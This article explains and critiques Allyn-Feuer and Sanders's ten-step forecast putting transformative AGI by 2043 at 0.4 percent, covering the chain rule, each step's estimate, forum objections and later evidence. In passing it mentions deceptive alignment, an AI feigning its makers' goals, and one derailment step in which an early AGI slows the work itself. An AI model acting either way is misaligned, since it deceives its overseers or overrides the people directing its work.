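# Multi-step probability estimates for transformative AI: the 0.4 percent forecast for 2043 and the dispute over it

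## What is being forecast, and how does a step-by-step estimate work?

In a multi-step estimate, a forecaster lists the steps an outcome requires, gives each step a probability and multiplies the probabilities together. Some forecasters have used this method for transformative AI, a loose term for artificial intelligence that would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. The best-known example is Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders's *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023). They define transformative artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that does nearly all valuable human work, at scale and at human cost or less, and they estimate a 0.4 percent chance of it by 2043.

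Allyn-Feuer and Sanders wrote the paper for a contest run by Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. Individual judges' probabilities for AGI by 2043 ranged from about 10 percent to about 45 percent (Open Philanthropy, 2023), or from about 25 times to more than 100 times the paper's estimate. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders did not expect higher inputs to close this gap. They wrote that getting above 10 percent seems to require step probabilities that feel unreasonably high, and they thought even 3 percent was unlikely.

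Their forecast is largely about speed, and they give a probability of 41 percent for 2100. In a forum discussion, Sanders guessed 3 percent for 2053, though he said he had not thought much about it. He said the ten extra years would allow for more chip factories, more efficient algorithms, larger sets of training data and time to recover from setbacks. He also thinks some form of AGI by 2043 is much more likely than transformative AGI. An AI that outdoes people at everything but costs too much to run would not count as transformative, nor would a cheap one that is brilliant at some jobs and useless at others.

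### The contest

Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) announced the AI Worldviews Contest in March 2023 to find considerations that might change its views on AI. Entrants had until 31 May to submit an essay on one of two questions. One was how likely it is that somebody develops AGI by 1 January 2043. The other was how likely humanity is to suffer an existential catastrophe through losing control of an AGI system, if AGI arrives by 2070. The organisers set aside $225,000 for six prizes, two each of $50,000, $37,500 and $25,000.

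For its contest, Open Philanthropy described AGI as something like AI that developers can quickly and affordably train to perform "nearly all economically and strategically valuable tasks at roughly human cost or less". Allyn-Feuer and Sanders take "nearly all" tasks in this demanding description to include physical ones, so their forecast also covers cheap and capable robots, and they set "human cost" at $25 an hour for one person's work. How strictly to read the description is open to argument, because Open Philanthropy conceded in a footnote that AGI is hard to define, explained that its real interest was the potential threat to humanity's existence, and welcomed entries about related ideas such as transformative AI or human-level AI.

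The $25 condition concerns inference cost, the cost of running a model after its developers have finished training it. That cost depends partly on computer speed, which engineers measure in FLOPS, or floating-point operations per second. One operation is a single piece of arithmetic, such as multiplying two decimal numbers. Speeds vary so widely that people compare them by orders of magnitude, each of which is a factor of ten, so three orders of magnitude make a factor of 1,000. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimate the useful computation of a human brain at 10^20 to 10^21 FLOPS. A hypothetical chip that runs at 10^15 FLOPS is five orders of magnitude short of the lower figure, so matching the brain would take 100,000 such chips running in parallel. At an invented price of $1 per chip per hour, they would cost $100,000 an hour to run, which is 4,000 times the $25 target.

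The contest drew 135 entries. Schukraft's *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* gave the results at the end of September 2023, and the paper by Allyn-Feuer and Sanders won nothing. Two thirds of the judges' marks depended on whether an essay changed their beliefs, and accepting the 0.4 percent estimate would have changed them a great deal, so the paper presumably did not convince them. But five of the six winning essays were about the risks of AI and only one was about its timing. That imbalance surprised Sanders, who called it a bit disappointing for everyone who had written about 2043. A very low estimate did not rule out a prize, since David Wheaton won $37,500 for an essay arguing that deceptive alignment, in which an AI pretends to share its makers' goals while holding others, is less than 1 percent likely by default. Schukraft also allowed that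 a different panel could reasonably have picked different winners. The result is therefore some evidence of what the judges found persuasive, but very little evidence of whether the estimate is right.

### The authors and their record

Allyn-Feuer has a doctorate in bioinformatics from the University of Michigan and was director of AI product at the drug company GSK when the paper appeared. Sanders has a doctorate in applied physics from Stanford and consulted for semiconductor companies before joining OpenAI as a research engineer. His results in forecasting competitions include 15th place out of roughly 10,000 in the SciCast technology tournament and first place out of about 1,000 in a contest on US economic output.

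Both men cite their track records as a reason not to dismiss the result too quickly. Allyn-Feuer lists public predictions he chose himself, including a warning on 24 January 2020 that the new coronavirus in Wuhan had a significant chance of becoming a pandemic, and a 2016 statement that fully self-driving cars would not be near commercial use by 2021. He says that other predictions of his were wrong, and readers can't calculate his success rate without the full list.

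Sanders's record is easier to weigh because other people scored his forecasts. In the comments on the Effective Altruism Forum page for *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely*, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano called the estimation strategy crazy but granted that success in practice should outweigh his theoretical doubts. He asked what the SciCast questions had been. Sanders listed some: how efficient a certain type of solar cell would get by a given date, whether Amazon would offer drone delivery by a given date, and how far a paraplegic person in a robotic exoskeleton would kick the ball at the opening of the World Cup in Brazil. Most ran for months or a few years. Sanders advised against putting much weight on his success, which he ascribed mostly to common sense, time and luck. That seems about right. The record is decent evidence that he can tell a 3 percent event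 from a 30 percent one over short spans. It doesn't directly support an estimate made by multiplying ten probabilities about the next twenty years, since none of the questions he listed resembles that.

He has some money on the subject too. Sanders mentions having wagered about $4,000 in public on AGI-fuelled economic growth by 2043.

### Multiplying conditional probabilities

The mathematics behind the estimate is elementary, but it is easy to get wrong. The conditional probability of B given A is the probability of B on the assumption that A has happened. Take all the cases in which A happens, and ask in what share of them B happens as well:

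P(B given A) = P(A and B) / P(A)

Multiplying both sides by P(A) gives the joint probability, that is, the probability that both events happen:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A)

For three events, treat "A and B" as a single event and repeat the move with C. The result is the chain rule:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

Each further event adds one more factor, the probability of that event given that all the earlier ones occur. The rule is exact whether or not the events are independent, as long as each factor is conditional in this way.

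Suppose a family can go boating with friends on Saturday only if the weather is dry, the friends come, and the boat hire is open. Half of all Saturdays are dry. On dry Saturdays, the friends come 80 percent of the time, and the boat hire opens 90 percent of the time whether or not they come. Out of 100 Saturdays, 50 are dry, the friends come on 40 of those, and the boat hire is open on 36 of those 40. The chain rule gives the same answer: 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.36, or 36 percent.

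Now suppose a hastier forecaster estimates each step separately. On wet Saturdays, the friends come only 20 percent of the time and the boat hire opens only 10 percent of the time. Averaged over wet and dry Saturdays, each happens 50 percent of the time. The forecaster multiplies 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 and gets 12.5 percent, about a third of the true figure. Each 50 percent is correct as an overall frequency, but multiplying them counts the rain three times, once as rain and twice more through its effect on the friends and the boat hire.

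Dependence can also make the correct probability lower than the hasty product. Suppose the boats are always available, but the family finally needs a parking space by the lake, which it can find on 80 percent of wet Saturdays and only 20 percent of dry ones. That is 50 percent overall again, so the hasty product is still 12.5 percent. The correct product is 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.2, or 8 percent, because parking is harder to find in good weather.

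Allyn-Feuer and Sanders are aware that the steps depend on one another. When Christiano compared their method to treating related quantities as separate hurdles, Sanders replied that one must multiply "cascading conditional probabilities" and that they had done so. Their ten steps, which run from new algorithms to the avoidance of wars and depressions, include dependence in both directions. In a world on its way to transformative AGI, they expect companies to build chip factories and power plants far faster than today, which raises the probabilities of those steps well above their unconditional values. They also expect such a world to run a higher risk of war and disruptive regulation, which makes the steps that require avoiding them less likely. The chain rule specifies only how to combine these probabilities. Whether Allyn-Feuer and Sanders adjusted them enough is a matter of judgement,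 and depends on how fully they imagined a world in which the earlier steps had succeeded.

There is a wrinkle in how the paper's own conditions work. Its last five steps concern derailment, meaning an event such as a war or a pandemic that delays transformative AGI past 2043. On a literal reading of the chain rule, their probabilities should assume that the first five steps have already happened. But if those have happened, transformative AGI already exists and there is nothing left to derail, as Sanders himself pointed out to a commenter. He restated the calculation in two parts:

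P(transformative AGI by 2043) = P(on track, if nothing derails it) × P(no derailment, given a world otherwise on track)

Here "on track" describes a world in which the first five steps would be complete by 2043 if no disaster or ban got in the way. Those steps may still be years from complete when a war or pandemic begins. This definition makes the calculation coherent, but it requires the forecaster to imagine whether a world that suffered a war would have been on track without it, which nobody can observe directly.

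### Necessary and sufficient steps

The chain rule gives only the probability that all the listed steps happen. To treat this as the probability of the outcome itself, a forecaster must also assume that every step is necessary, so the outcome cannot happen if any step fails, and that the steps together are sufficient, so the outcome is certain once they have all happened. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders claim that both assumptions hold for their list.

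It helps to write out what the assumptions do. Let T be the outcome and S the event that every step on the list happens. Either S happens or it does not, so

P(T) = P(S) × P(T given S) + P(not S) × P(T given not S)

If the steps are sufficient, P(T given S) equals 1. If each is also necessary, P(T given not S) equals 0, so the second term of the sum is 0. Then P(T) = P(S), and the forecast is the product of the steps' probabilities.

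A failure of sufficiency makes the product too high. If the family's car breaks down on 6 of its 36 good Saturdays, it goes boating on only 30. A failure of necessity makes the product too low. If a neighbour lends the family a boat on the 4 dry Saturdays when the friends come but the boat hire is shut, the total rises to 40. Both errors are small in the boating case, but when the product is only 0.4 percent, the second can be far larger than the first. If the ten steps are not quite sufficient, the estimate can fall by at most 0.4 percentage points. But if transformative AGI still has a 10 percent chance of arriving by some other route when at least one step fails, which happens in 99.6 percent of cases, the total becomes 0.4 + 9.96, or a little over 10 percent, which is where the judges' range begins. Even a 1 percent chance in those cases would more than triple the estimate.

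The soundness of the estimate therefore depends almost entirely on whether each step is necessary. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders considered whether they had overlooked parallel paths to the same result. They answered that they had kept their steps generic enough to cover the alternatives, without tying them to any particular algorithm or timetable. Christiano was not persuaded, because he thought a war or a chip shortage would make AGI harder to build by 2043 but not impossible.

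## How do ten steps come to 0.4 percent?

In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders start from seven events that must all happen. They get ten steps by splitting two of these, avoiding deliberate slowdowns and avoiding outside disasters, into smaller parts. Each probability in the table assumes that the steps above it succeed, subject to the qualification about derailment described earlier. The last column shows the running product.

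| Step | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody invents algorithms for transformative AGI | 60% | 60% |
| AGIs learn faster than humans | 40% | 24% |
| Running costs fall below $25 an hour | 16% | 3.8% |
| Companies make cheap, capable robots at scale | 60% | 2.3% |
| Production of chips and power grows massively | 46% | 1.1% |
| Regulation does not derail progress | 70% | 0.74% |
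| AI-caused delay does not derail it | 90% | 0.67% |
| War does not derail it | 70% | 0.47% |
| Pandemics do not derail it | 90% | 0.42% |
| Severe depression does not derail it | 95% | 0.40% |

"AI-caused delay" covers the case where an early AGI, clever but expensive, warns people to slow down or slows the work itself.

The first five steps are about technology and industry, and they multiply to 0.60 × 0.40 × 0.16 × 0.60 × 0.46 = 0.0106, or about 1.1 percent. This is the probability Allyn-Feuer and Sanders would give transformative AGI by 2043 if there were no derailments, meaning wars, pandemics, depressions, bans or other slowdowns. The five derailment steps multiply to 0.377, or about 38 percent, which brings the estimate down to 0.0040, or 0.4 percent. The derailment steps take up a good deal of the paper, but they reduce the estimate by less than a factor of three, while the technology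 and industry steps reduce it by a factor of about 94.

Apart from the 16 percent for running costs, none of the ten numbers looks especially low. Their geometric mean, the single probability that would give the same overall probability if all ten steps had it, is the tenth root of 0.004, or about 58 percent. For an overall probability of 10 percent, the steps would need to average about 79 percent each, and for 50 percent, about 93 percent. Over ten steps, raising the average from 58 to 79 percent multiplies the overall probability by 25.

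Raising any one step to 100 percent still leaves the total low. The change divides the total by that step's original probability, so a reader who is certain that the running-cost step will succeed gets 0.4 / 0.16, or 2.5 percent. Certainty about the learning step gives 1 percent, and certainty about avoiding a depression gives 0.42 percent.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders invite readers to try their own numbers, and they give some examples. If the algorithm and learning steps are certain to succeed and none of the five derailments happens, the estimate is 0.16 × 0.60 × 0.46, or 4.4 percent. If instead the robot and chip production steps are certain to succeed and the cost step rises to 80 percent, the estimate is about 7 percent. To get past 10 percent, they double the probability of every technology step, capping each at 100 percent, and rule out deliberate slowdowns by people or AIs. The result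 is about 14 percent, under assumptions they call extreme.

Several commenters on the Effective Altruism Forum thought the algorithm and learning steps were close to certain, and one thought robots hardly mattered. But a reader who sets all three steps to 100 percent still gets only 2.8 percent, and would also have to raise the computing-cost step from 16 to about 58 percent to reach 10 percent. The dispute over computing costs therefore matters more to the total than the disputes over algorithms, learning and robots, although most of the evidence since 2023 concerns those three.

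### Algorithms: 60 percent

Christiano asked whether the 60 percent estimate was the chance that AI algorithms could produce AGI with any amount of computing. Sanders replied that the missing 40 percent was the chance of reaching 2043 without algorithms that can learn nearly any human task with a realistic amount of time and computing. He thought higher estimates were completely reasonable, but he struggled to justify anything near 100 percent.

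*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* bases its case for doubt on four tasks that look far easier than AGI but that AI had not mastered by mid-2023: walking, simulating a worm, driving and reading medical scans.

An ant has about 250,000 neurons and walks as soon as it emerges from its larval state. Boston Dynamics, the robot maker, had worked on walking for thirty years, and its machines could do parkour, but its engineers had written the control rules explicitly. Robots that learned to walk with a single neural network did much worse. One that DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, had trained to play football, largely in simulation, still tripped regularly on flat ground. Christiano thought this was the wrong comparison. Ants don't learn to walk either, because their controllers evolved, so he thought they should be compared with robots whose controllers were written by engineers, which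 already seem to move better than small animals do. His objection seems methodologically right. The example is still evidence that learned walking was immature in 2023, but that is much weaker than evidence that walking needs some undiscovered algorithm.

The worm is *C. elegans*, a nematode with 302 neurons and 95 muscle cells. Biologists have mapped all of these cells and the connections between the neurons. The OpenWorm project set out to reproduce the animal's behaviour in software, and its leaders expected success by 2014, or by 2020 at the latest. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders report that after a decade of work the simulated worms could neither crawl nor eat. They don't expect AGI to come from simulating brains, but they use the worm to show how poorly anyone can replicate even the tiniest nervous system. Copying a particular animal is a different job from building a program that does useful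 work, so this is probably the weakest evidence about AGI among their four examples.

Radiology is a more interesting case because it is a real job with plenty of data. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern neural networks, said that hospitals should stop training radiologists. He thought it obvious that AI would outperform them within five years, though he said it might take ten. Seven years later, US regulators had approved about 200 radiology algorithms, but there was a global shortage of radiologists. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders quote an explanation from Kevin Fischer, who obtained one of the first approvals for machine learning in the field. He says that radiologists use a mental three-dimensional model of the brain, can recognise a rare condition after seeing one example, and spend much of the day talking to other doctors. Hospitals are also reluctant to share their data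 and differ from one another, so an algorithm that works in one may fail in another.

Test results had also misled people. If researchers split scans at random into a training set and a test set, scans from the same patient can end up in both, and the system scores better on the test than it will on new patients.

Only some of these obstacles come from the limits of the AI itself; the rest come from how hospitals work. An AI that matched radiologists at everything would still face regulators, locked databases and cautious managers. Slow adoption is therefore decent evidence about how long it takes for AI to be "deployed at scale", but only partial evidence about whether the necessary algorithms are missing. The pattern continued after the paper appeared. By mid-2025, the US regulator's list of AI-enabled medical devices had passed 1,000 entries, most of them for radiology, and hospitals were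 still competing to hire radiologists. Hinton's outer limit of ten years ended in 2026.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders collected 31 predictions, made between 1940 and 2023, of when self-driving cars would arrive. They graded 27 as too optimistic and left the other four open. This is weaker evidence than the count suggests, because eight of the predictions come from the head of Tesla, and because they were collecting promises, which left out anyone who expected a long wait. They also note that a few predictions might count as correct if a pilot taxi service is enough. Still, the mistaken predictions include ones from General Motors in the 1950s, the Nobel laureate Herbert Simon in the 1960s and several car company executives in the 2010s, which is reason to be a little more cautious about confident dates.

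Allyn-Feuer and Sanders conclude that something fundamental is missing, and they consider it a bad sign that nobody can say what. It might be a network design, a training method, a way of building datasets, or several things at once. They see the same unreliability in language models. A nonprofit had just withdrawn a chatbot for people with eating disorders within days of its launch because it gave advice that could make anorexia worse, which it had not done in thousands of test conversations. There was also reason for hope. Researchers had invented both the transformer, the network design behind modern language models, and another important type of network within the first decade of training on graphics chips, and twenty years remained. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders settle on 60 percent as a compromise, but their four examples give no reason to choose that number over 50 or 85.

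Christiano's deeper complaint was that algorithms and computing power mostly substitute for each other. A weak algorithm with a lot of computing power can often match a better one with little, so "we have the algorithms" is too unclear an event to assign a probability to. He guessed that the techniques of 2013 could do more or less anything AI did in 2023, given much more computing power and some fiddling.

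Another commenter took this idea to its limit by imagining one gigantic model, trained with 10^50 operations, that learns to predict all the data people have ever produced and to play every computer game. The commenter gave this plan a 50 percent chance of producing AGI with the algorithms of 2013 and 80 percent with those of 2023. Sanders restated the plan to check that he had understood it, then put the chance of success on the first attempt at 0.0 percent, to the nearest tenth. If the commenter is right, the algorithm step is nearly redundant, and the main question is how cheaply people can run what they already know how to build. Sanders's view implies that a machine could predict everything on every hard drive and still be unable to plan, or to pick up a skill that its data barely covers. No experiment can settle the disagreement, because 10^50 operations is far beyond any physically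 possible computer.

### Learning faster than humans: 40 percent

This step confused readers more than any other, partly because of its name. AI systems already learn many things faster than people do. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders mean reinforcement learning, in which a system tries something, receives a reward or a penalty, and adjusts. Specifically, they mean the sequential kind, where each attempt depends on the result of the one before.

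Allyn-Feuer and Sanders argue that people learn almost every important skill by sequential trial and error in the real world, which takes 20 to 30 years from birth for a skilled profession. A faster computer can process each result more quickly, but it can't make the result arrive sooner. An AI chef refining a soufflé over a hundred successive attempts has to wait for each one to bake. The two also expect hardware able to run human-scale models to arrive only shortly before 2043. If AIs then had to learn at a human pace, the algorithms and chips would exist in 2043, but artificial chemists and lawyers wouldn't until about 2073. So they think transformative AGI by 2043 requires a faster way for AIs to learn.

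Allyn-Feuer and Sanders describe three ways AIs might learn tasks faster. Developers could build realistic simulations of the tasks and let AIs practise there. They could record enormous amounts of human activity, with cameras or even sensors on people's bodies, and train AIs on the recordings. Or they could have many copies of an AI practise in the real world at once and pool what they learn in a shared model. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders doubt that any of these would work quickly enough across the whole economy. They also wonder whether anyone would bother, since the slow method would deliver the same result a generation later. They put the probability of this step at 40 percent and suspect that this is too high.

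That last consideration is odd, because a company that could have artificial lawyers in 2045 rather than 2073 would have a very strong reason to make the effort.

The probability of this step depends mostly on the 2043 deadline. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders drop the step from their estimate for 2100, since an AGI invented in 2060 would have forty years to learn. Sanders wrote that learning time would not be a blocker if AGI existed today, but that if it arrived in 2038, only about four years would remain to train it for nearly every job. The 40 percent therefore depends on an unstated forecast of when the other pieces will be ready. Someone who expects them by 2030 should give this step a much higher probability, even if they agree with Allyn-Feuer and Sanders about how learning works.

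Most of the objections concerned parallel training. Christiano said that developers can easily run tens of thousands of copies of a system, and that reinforcement learning already works this way. He thought 10,000 copies could cut the waiting time by at least a factor of ten, which would be enough for the argument. He guessed from existing methods that a system might need about 10,000 rounds of practice in sequence, with a huge number of copies practising in each round. At an hour per round, that would take a little over a year. He added that people learn new physical skills, such as operating an unfamiliar machine, in tens of hours because they transfer what they know from other tasks. An AI, he said, would have even more to transfer from.

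He also described a way around the problem. People learn to do research in about 20 years, mostly without having to wait for slow physical processes. An AI that runs ten times faster could learn it in two years, and could then help speed up everything else.

Other commenters stressed that AIs can be copied. Every medical student has to spend years learning medicine, but once one AI has learned it, its developer can copy that AI to every hospital. This is true, and Allyn-Feuer and Sanders say so too. They imagine training one artificial medicinal chemist and deploying hundreds of copies in a drug company. Copying means that only one AI has to go through each apprenticeship, but it doesn't make the apprenticeship shorter. If a skill really takes eight years of sequential practice, the first AI to have it will appear after eight years. Copying does let developers train one AI per profession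 at the same time, so the total wait is the length of the longest apprenticeship rather than the sum of them all.

When people pointed to the speed of language models, Sanders replied that some models learning some things faster than humans does not show that AGI will learn everything faster. He also said that the slow part is the cycle of deploying a system, gathering data, retraining it and deploying it again to gather a different kind of data, not the training run. A critic suggested that an AGI might need much less feedback than a person. Sanders agreed that it might, but said that he and Allyn-Feuer did not consider it certain.

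His examples were jobs whose results are slow, rare or expensive to observe. Companies very rarely appoint a chief executive with less than two years' experience, however clever, because the job depends on relationships with customers, suppliers and staff. He could not picture a system becoming the world's best swimming instructor through massively parallel trial and error on children, but conceded that this might be a failure of imagination. An AI might first become excellent at AI research, then at many other things, and apply that understanding to teaching swimming without any child drowning. He said he was open to a higher number for this step, though his co-author was more pessimistic.

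Developments in reinforcement learning since then partly support both sides. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, and R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, learned to reason through trial and error on problems such as mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer. This became a standard part of training, and by late 2026 the best models could do professional-level work in both fields. That roughly fits what Allyn-Feuer and Sanders wrote, that AI might speed itself up in domains that are easy to simulate and less so where feedback comes from the world. But mathematics and programming are also the skills that Christiano's route through automated research needs most, which counts against the pair's 40 percent estimate. Feedback on tasks such as swimming lessons is still as slow as it was. Whether that matters depends on how literally one takes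 "nearly all" valuable work, and on whether models that are good at mathematics and programming find better ways to train AI on tasks with slow feedback.

### Self-driving cars as evidence

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders use driving as an example in two steps. In the algorithm step it is a task that AI had failed to master, and in the learning step it is a task with slow feedback. AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing system, taught itself chess by playing 44 million games in nine hours, while Waymo, the self-driving company owned by Google's parent, had been working on driving for 14 years by 2023. A chess program can simulate its game perfectly and compute who has won, but a driving program learns partly from imperfect simulations and partly from real cars, with paid staff to supervise them and label what happened. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders put the industry's spending at around $100 billion over a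 decade. By the end of 2022 Uber and Lyft had given up their own programmes, and Argo AI, which Ford and Volkswagen backed, had closed.

A critic in the forum discussion objected that the failure of self-driving cars was being used as evidence for several claims at once. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders hold that the algorithms of 2023 were inadequate and that the computers were far too weak to match a brain. Either problem would be enough to explain why cars couldn't drive themselves, so the critic questioned how the same failure could also show that slow feedback is a separate obstacle.

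This charge is quite serious because the probability for the learning step is supposed to assume that the algorithm step has succeeded. The relevant question is therefore how quickly a system with human-grade algorithms would learn to drive. The car companies of the 2010s had no such system, so their experience is little evidence of how quickly one would learn. The only drivers with human-grade algorithms are humans, and a teenager learns in some tens of hours on ordinary roads with ordinary feedback. Sanders often cited teenagers to show how slowly AI learns, but they also show that the real world supplies enough feedback for a good learner. One commenter fairly pointed out that teenagers have years of practice at seeing and predicting things before their first lesson, though a general-purpose AI would presumably have some too.

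The same critic put numbers on the computing half of the charge. The paper's estimates imply a less than 15 percent chance that anyone will be able to match a human brain with 10^17 FLOPS by 2043. If driving takes a tenth of a brain, it would need 10^16 FLOPS, and the computers in self-driving cars run at about 10^14. By these estimates it would be astonishing if the cars worked at all, so anyone who accepts the estimates can learn little from the cars' failure.

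Sanders called this an excellent argument and said that perhaps he should change his view, though he felt resistant. He thought that cars that crashed about as rarely as people were still far worse than people at handling crowded car parks, unmapped routes, unusual signs, heavy snow and a firefighter waving them around a burning vehicle, and that those abilities might require several orders of magnitude more computing. He also tried his own method on driving. Assuming that driving takes 1 percent of a brain, and allowing four orders of magnitude of error either way, he got a range of 10^14 to 10^23 FLOPS. The real figure is at the very bottom of that range. He didn't find this shocking, given that the cars had taken 13 years to get there and were still worse than human drivers, but he admitted that his reasoning might be motivated. The result suggests that the method overestimates, though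 one result at the edge of a range nine orders of magnitude wide doesn't refute it. This matters more for the cost step than for this one.

*self driving car bets*, a post on the forum LessWrong, takes the slow arrival of self-driving cars seriously but reaches a very different estimate. The delay had lowered the writer's expectations about AI, but they still gave at least a 30 percent chance of "truly crazy stuff" within ten years. According to the post, people working on self-driving cars tended to think that 30 percent by July 2023 was too high, while the AGI researchers the writer most respects tended to think that 30 percent by July 2033 was too low. If insiders were sceptical about cars but are not sceptical about AGI, chief executives' many broken promises about cars are weaker evidence about AGI.

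Sanders's 2018 forecasts about self-driving cars have all held up well. He wrote that self-driving was certainly solvable, and gave a 90 percent chance that nobody would be able to buy a self-driving car by 2025 and a 90 percent chance that such cars would work as taxis years before going on sale. He expected them to spread slowly, one city at a time, starting in the United States.

When the critic asked him how future progress in driving would change his view of AGI, he gave a list:

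| What happens | How Sanders would update on AGI |
|---|---|
| Most cars and trucks still need drivers in 2043 | Strongly down |
| In 2030 driverless taxis still struggle with crowded car parks and rare situations | Down |
| By 2030 driverless taxis are common across the US, but rare worldwide, and private self-driving cars are rare | No change |
| By 2030 self-driving is superhuman on many measures, not only crash rates | Up |
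| By 2030 self-driving systems quickly learn new areas, signs and rules, and spread rapidly across all countries | Strongly up |

He expected the outcome in the middle row. He also thought there was a 75 percent chance that a human tourist would still be the better driver in an unfamiliar city in 2030.

Sanders deserves credit for writing down in advance what would change his mind, which few people in this debate have done. But his list has no numbers in the right-hand column, and the arithmetic of the ten steps limits how far it could move the total. If self-driving cars spread to every country by 2030 and he became certain of both the algorithm step and the learning step, the estimate would rise from 0.4 to about 1.7 percent. To raise it further, he would also have to conclude that the cost step was wrong.

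The record so far is closest to the middle row. Cruise, whose driverless cars Sanders enjoyed riding in San Francisco in 2023, lost its California permits that October after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian, and General Motors stopped funding Cruise's taxi business in December 2024. Waymo kept growing, and by the middle of 2025 it was providing about 250,000 paid driverless rides a week in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Chinese companies were also running driverless taxis in several cities in China. One of the examples in Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's 2023 paper was that AI drivers of human cost and quality were "not obvious" even by 2043. Waymo's scale two years later makes their doubt about quality much harder to sustain, but not yet their doubt about cost.

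### Robots: 60 percent

*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* argues that an AGI that exists only in data centres would change less than people imagine. About 90 percent of the world's workers earn less than $25 an hour, so an AGI at that price would be worth using only for the best-paid jobs. Without a body, it could do only the ones that people do entirely on computers. Readers who disagree can set this step's probability to 100 percent, which raises the overall estimate to 0.67 percent.

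Allyn-Feuer and Sanders then calculate how much a robot can cost. Trucks last about 12,000 hours, tractors 4,000 to 10,000, and computer-controlled milling machines about 30,000, so they assume a robot body would last 20,000. They divide the $25 an hour into $15 for computing and $10 for the body, which allows $200,000 for a body over 20,000 hours. Boston Dynamics was selling Spot, its four-legged robot, for $75,000. Its humanoid, Atlas, is about three times the size and has three times as many moving joints, so a humanoid might cost around $200,000 if the company ever sold one. Tesla was promising a humanoid for $20,000.

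The price of robots therefore looked manageable, and they worried more about how many could be made. Suppose that AGIs did the work of 500 million people, a tenth of the world's workers, at 2,000 hours a year each, and that 80 percent of that work needed a robot body. Robots would then work 800 billion hours a year. If each one lasted 20,000 hours, factories would have to make 40 million a year just to replace those that wore out. Tesla made its first sports car in about the same small numbers as Spot, and it took 13 years to go from that car to making a million cars a year.

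A tenth of the world's work is much less than the "nearly all" in the definition, which, taken literally, would require roughly ten times as many robots. On this point, at least, assuming only a tenth favors the forecast that the paper argues against.

Christiano objected that nobody can say how good a robot must be without first saying how good the AI is. A sufficiently capable AI could do the work with the robot bodies of 2023, a weak one would need bodies far better than human ones, and one in between could manage with humanoids. Sanders disagreed about the bodies, noting that human ones repair themselves, last for decades, use very little energy and have excellent sensors. His best evidence was that remote-controlled robots are rare. Many people around the world would gladly steer a robot for a dollar an hour, but hardly anyone employs them to do it. He argued that if human intelligence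 can't make today's robot bodies profitable, artificial intelligence of the same quality wouldn't either.

That argument is clever because it separates a robot's hardware from its software. Much of what makes robots bad, such as falling over and fumbling, comes from their software, which the robot step assumes is already solved. The 60 percent should therefore reflect only mechanical problems and manufacturing. Remote control isn't a perfect test, since delays and poor touch feedback would hinder a human operator more than an AI inside the machine, but it's a better test than anything else in the discussion.

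Another commenter thought robots hardly mattered, because an AGI could hire or persuade people to do physical work for it. Sanders agreed that an AGI could have great influence that way, but said it would be a little silly to claim that machines had automated all human work if the chief executive was an AGI and everyone else still had to go to the office.

Robot prices have since fallen faster than the paper's calculation required. The Chinese company Unitree began selling a small humanoid for about $16,000 in 2024, and 1X opened orders for a $20,000 household humanoid in October 2025. At $20,000, a robot meets the $10 an hour target if it lasts 2,000 hours, or one working year. 1X also planned to have human operators remotely guide the robot through chores it had not yet learned. Sanders had taken the absence of a market for remotely operated robots as evidence, but that market has at least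 begun to appear.

Makers worldwide shipped fewer than 20,000 humanoid robots in 2025, compared with the 40 million a year in the calculation. Shipments would have to grow by a little over 50 percent a year to reach that number by 2043. Tesla grew faster than that as it went from hundreds of cars to a million, though such growth is harder to sustain at larger volumes. The step also assumes that cheap, human-level software already exists to drive demand, so 60 percent looks somewhat low.

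## How much computing would human-level AI need, and at what cost?

The lowest of the ten probabilities is the 16 percent for running costs below $25 an hour. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders reach it by combining uncertain estimates of how much computing an AGI would need and how cheap computing will become. They start from the human brain to estimate how much computing is needed.

### From neurons to 10^20 FLOPS

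In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, estimated that the brain runs at about 10^15 floating-point operations per second (FLOPS). A brain has about 10^15 synapses, the junctions between nerve cells, and each fires about once a second. Cotra counted each firing as one operation, and often allowed an extra factor of ten to be safe. In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders raise this estimate by a factor of about 100,000.

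Three of the five orders of magnitude come from the complexity of real neurons. An artificial neuron adds up weighted numbers and applies a simple function, whereas a biological synapse contains hundreds of proteins. When David Beniaguev and other neuroscientists trained an artificial network to reproduce the signals of one common type of brain cell, they needed about 1,000 artificial neurons. The other two orders come from timing. A neuron can fire about 100 times a second, and it processes its inputs even when it isn't firing. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders compare counting only the firings to estimating the size of a computer file by counting only the 1s. They arrive at 10^20 to 10^21 FLOPS.

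### How the 16 percent comes about

In 2023 the leading AI chip was Nvidia's H100, which could do about 10^15 useful operations a second. The lowest cloud price that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders found was $4.76 an hour, and they assumed $2.50 for very large orders. Matching a brain would take 100,000 to a million of these chips, which at that price would cost $250,000 to $2.5 million an hour. Reaching $25 an hour would mean cutting that cost by four to five orders of magnitude. They require a cut of at least five, because the $25 must also cover training and robot bodies.

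They don't expect better chips to provide most of the needed improvement. Between the H100 and its predecessor, computing per dollar rose about 2.1 times in three years, or 27 percent a year. Fifteen more years at that pace would give a factor of about 38 and leave five years before 2043 to mass-produce the resulting chips. They also saw signs of a slowdown, since the H100 had 50 percent more transistors than its predecessor but each transistor cost slightly more. They settled on an improvement of one to two orders of magnitude in computing per dollar.

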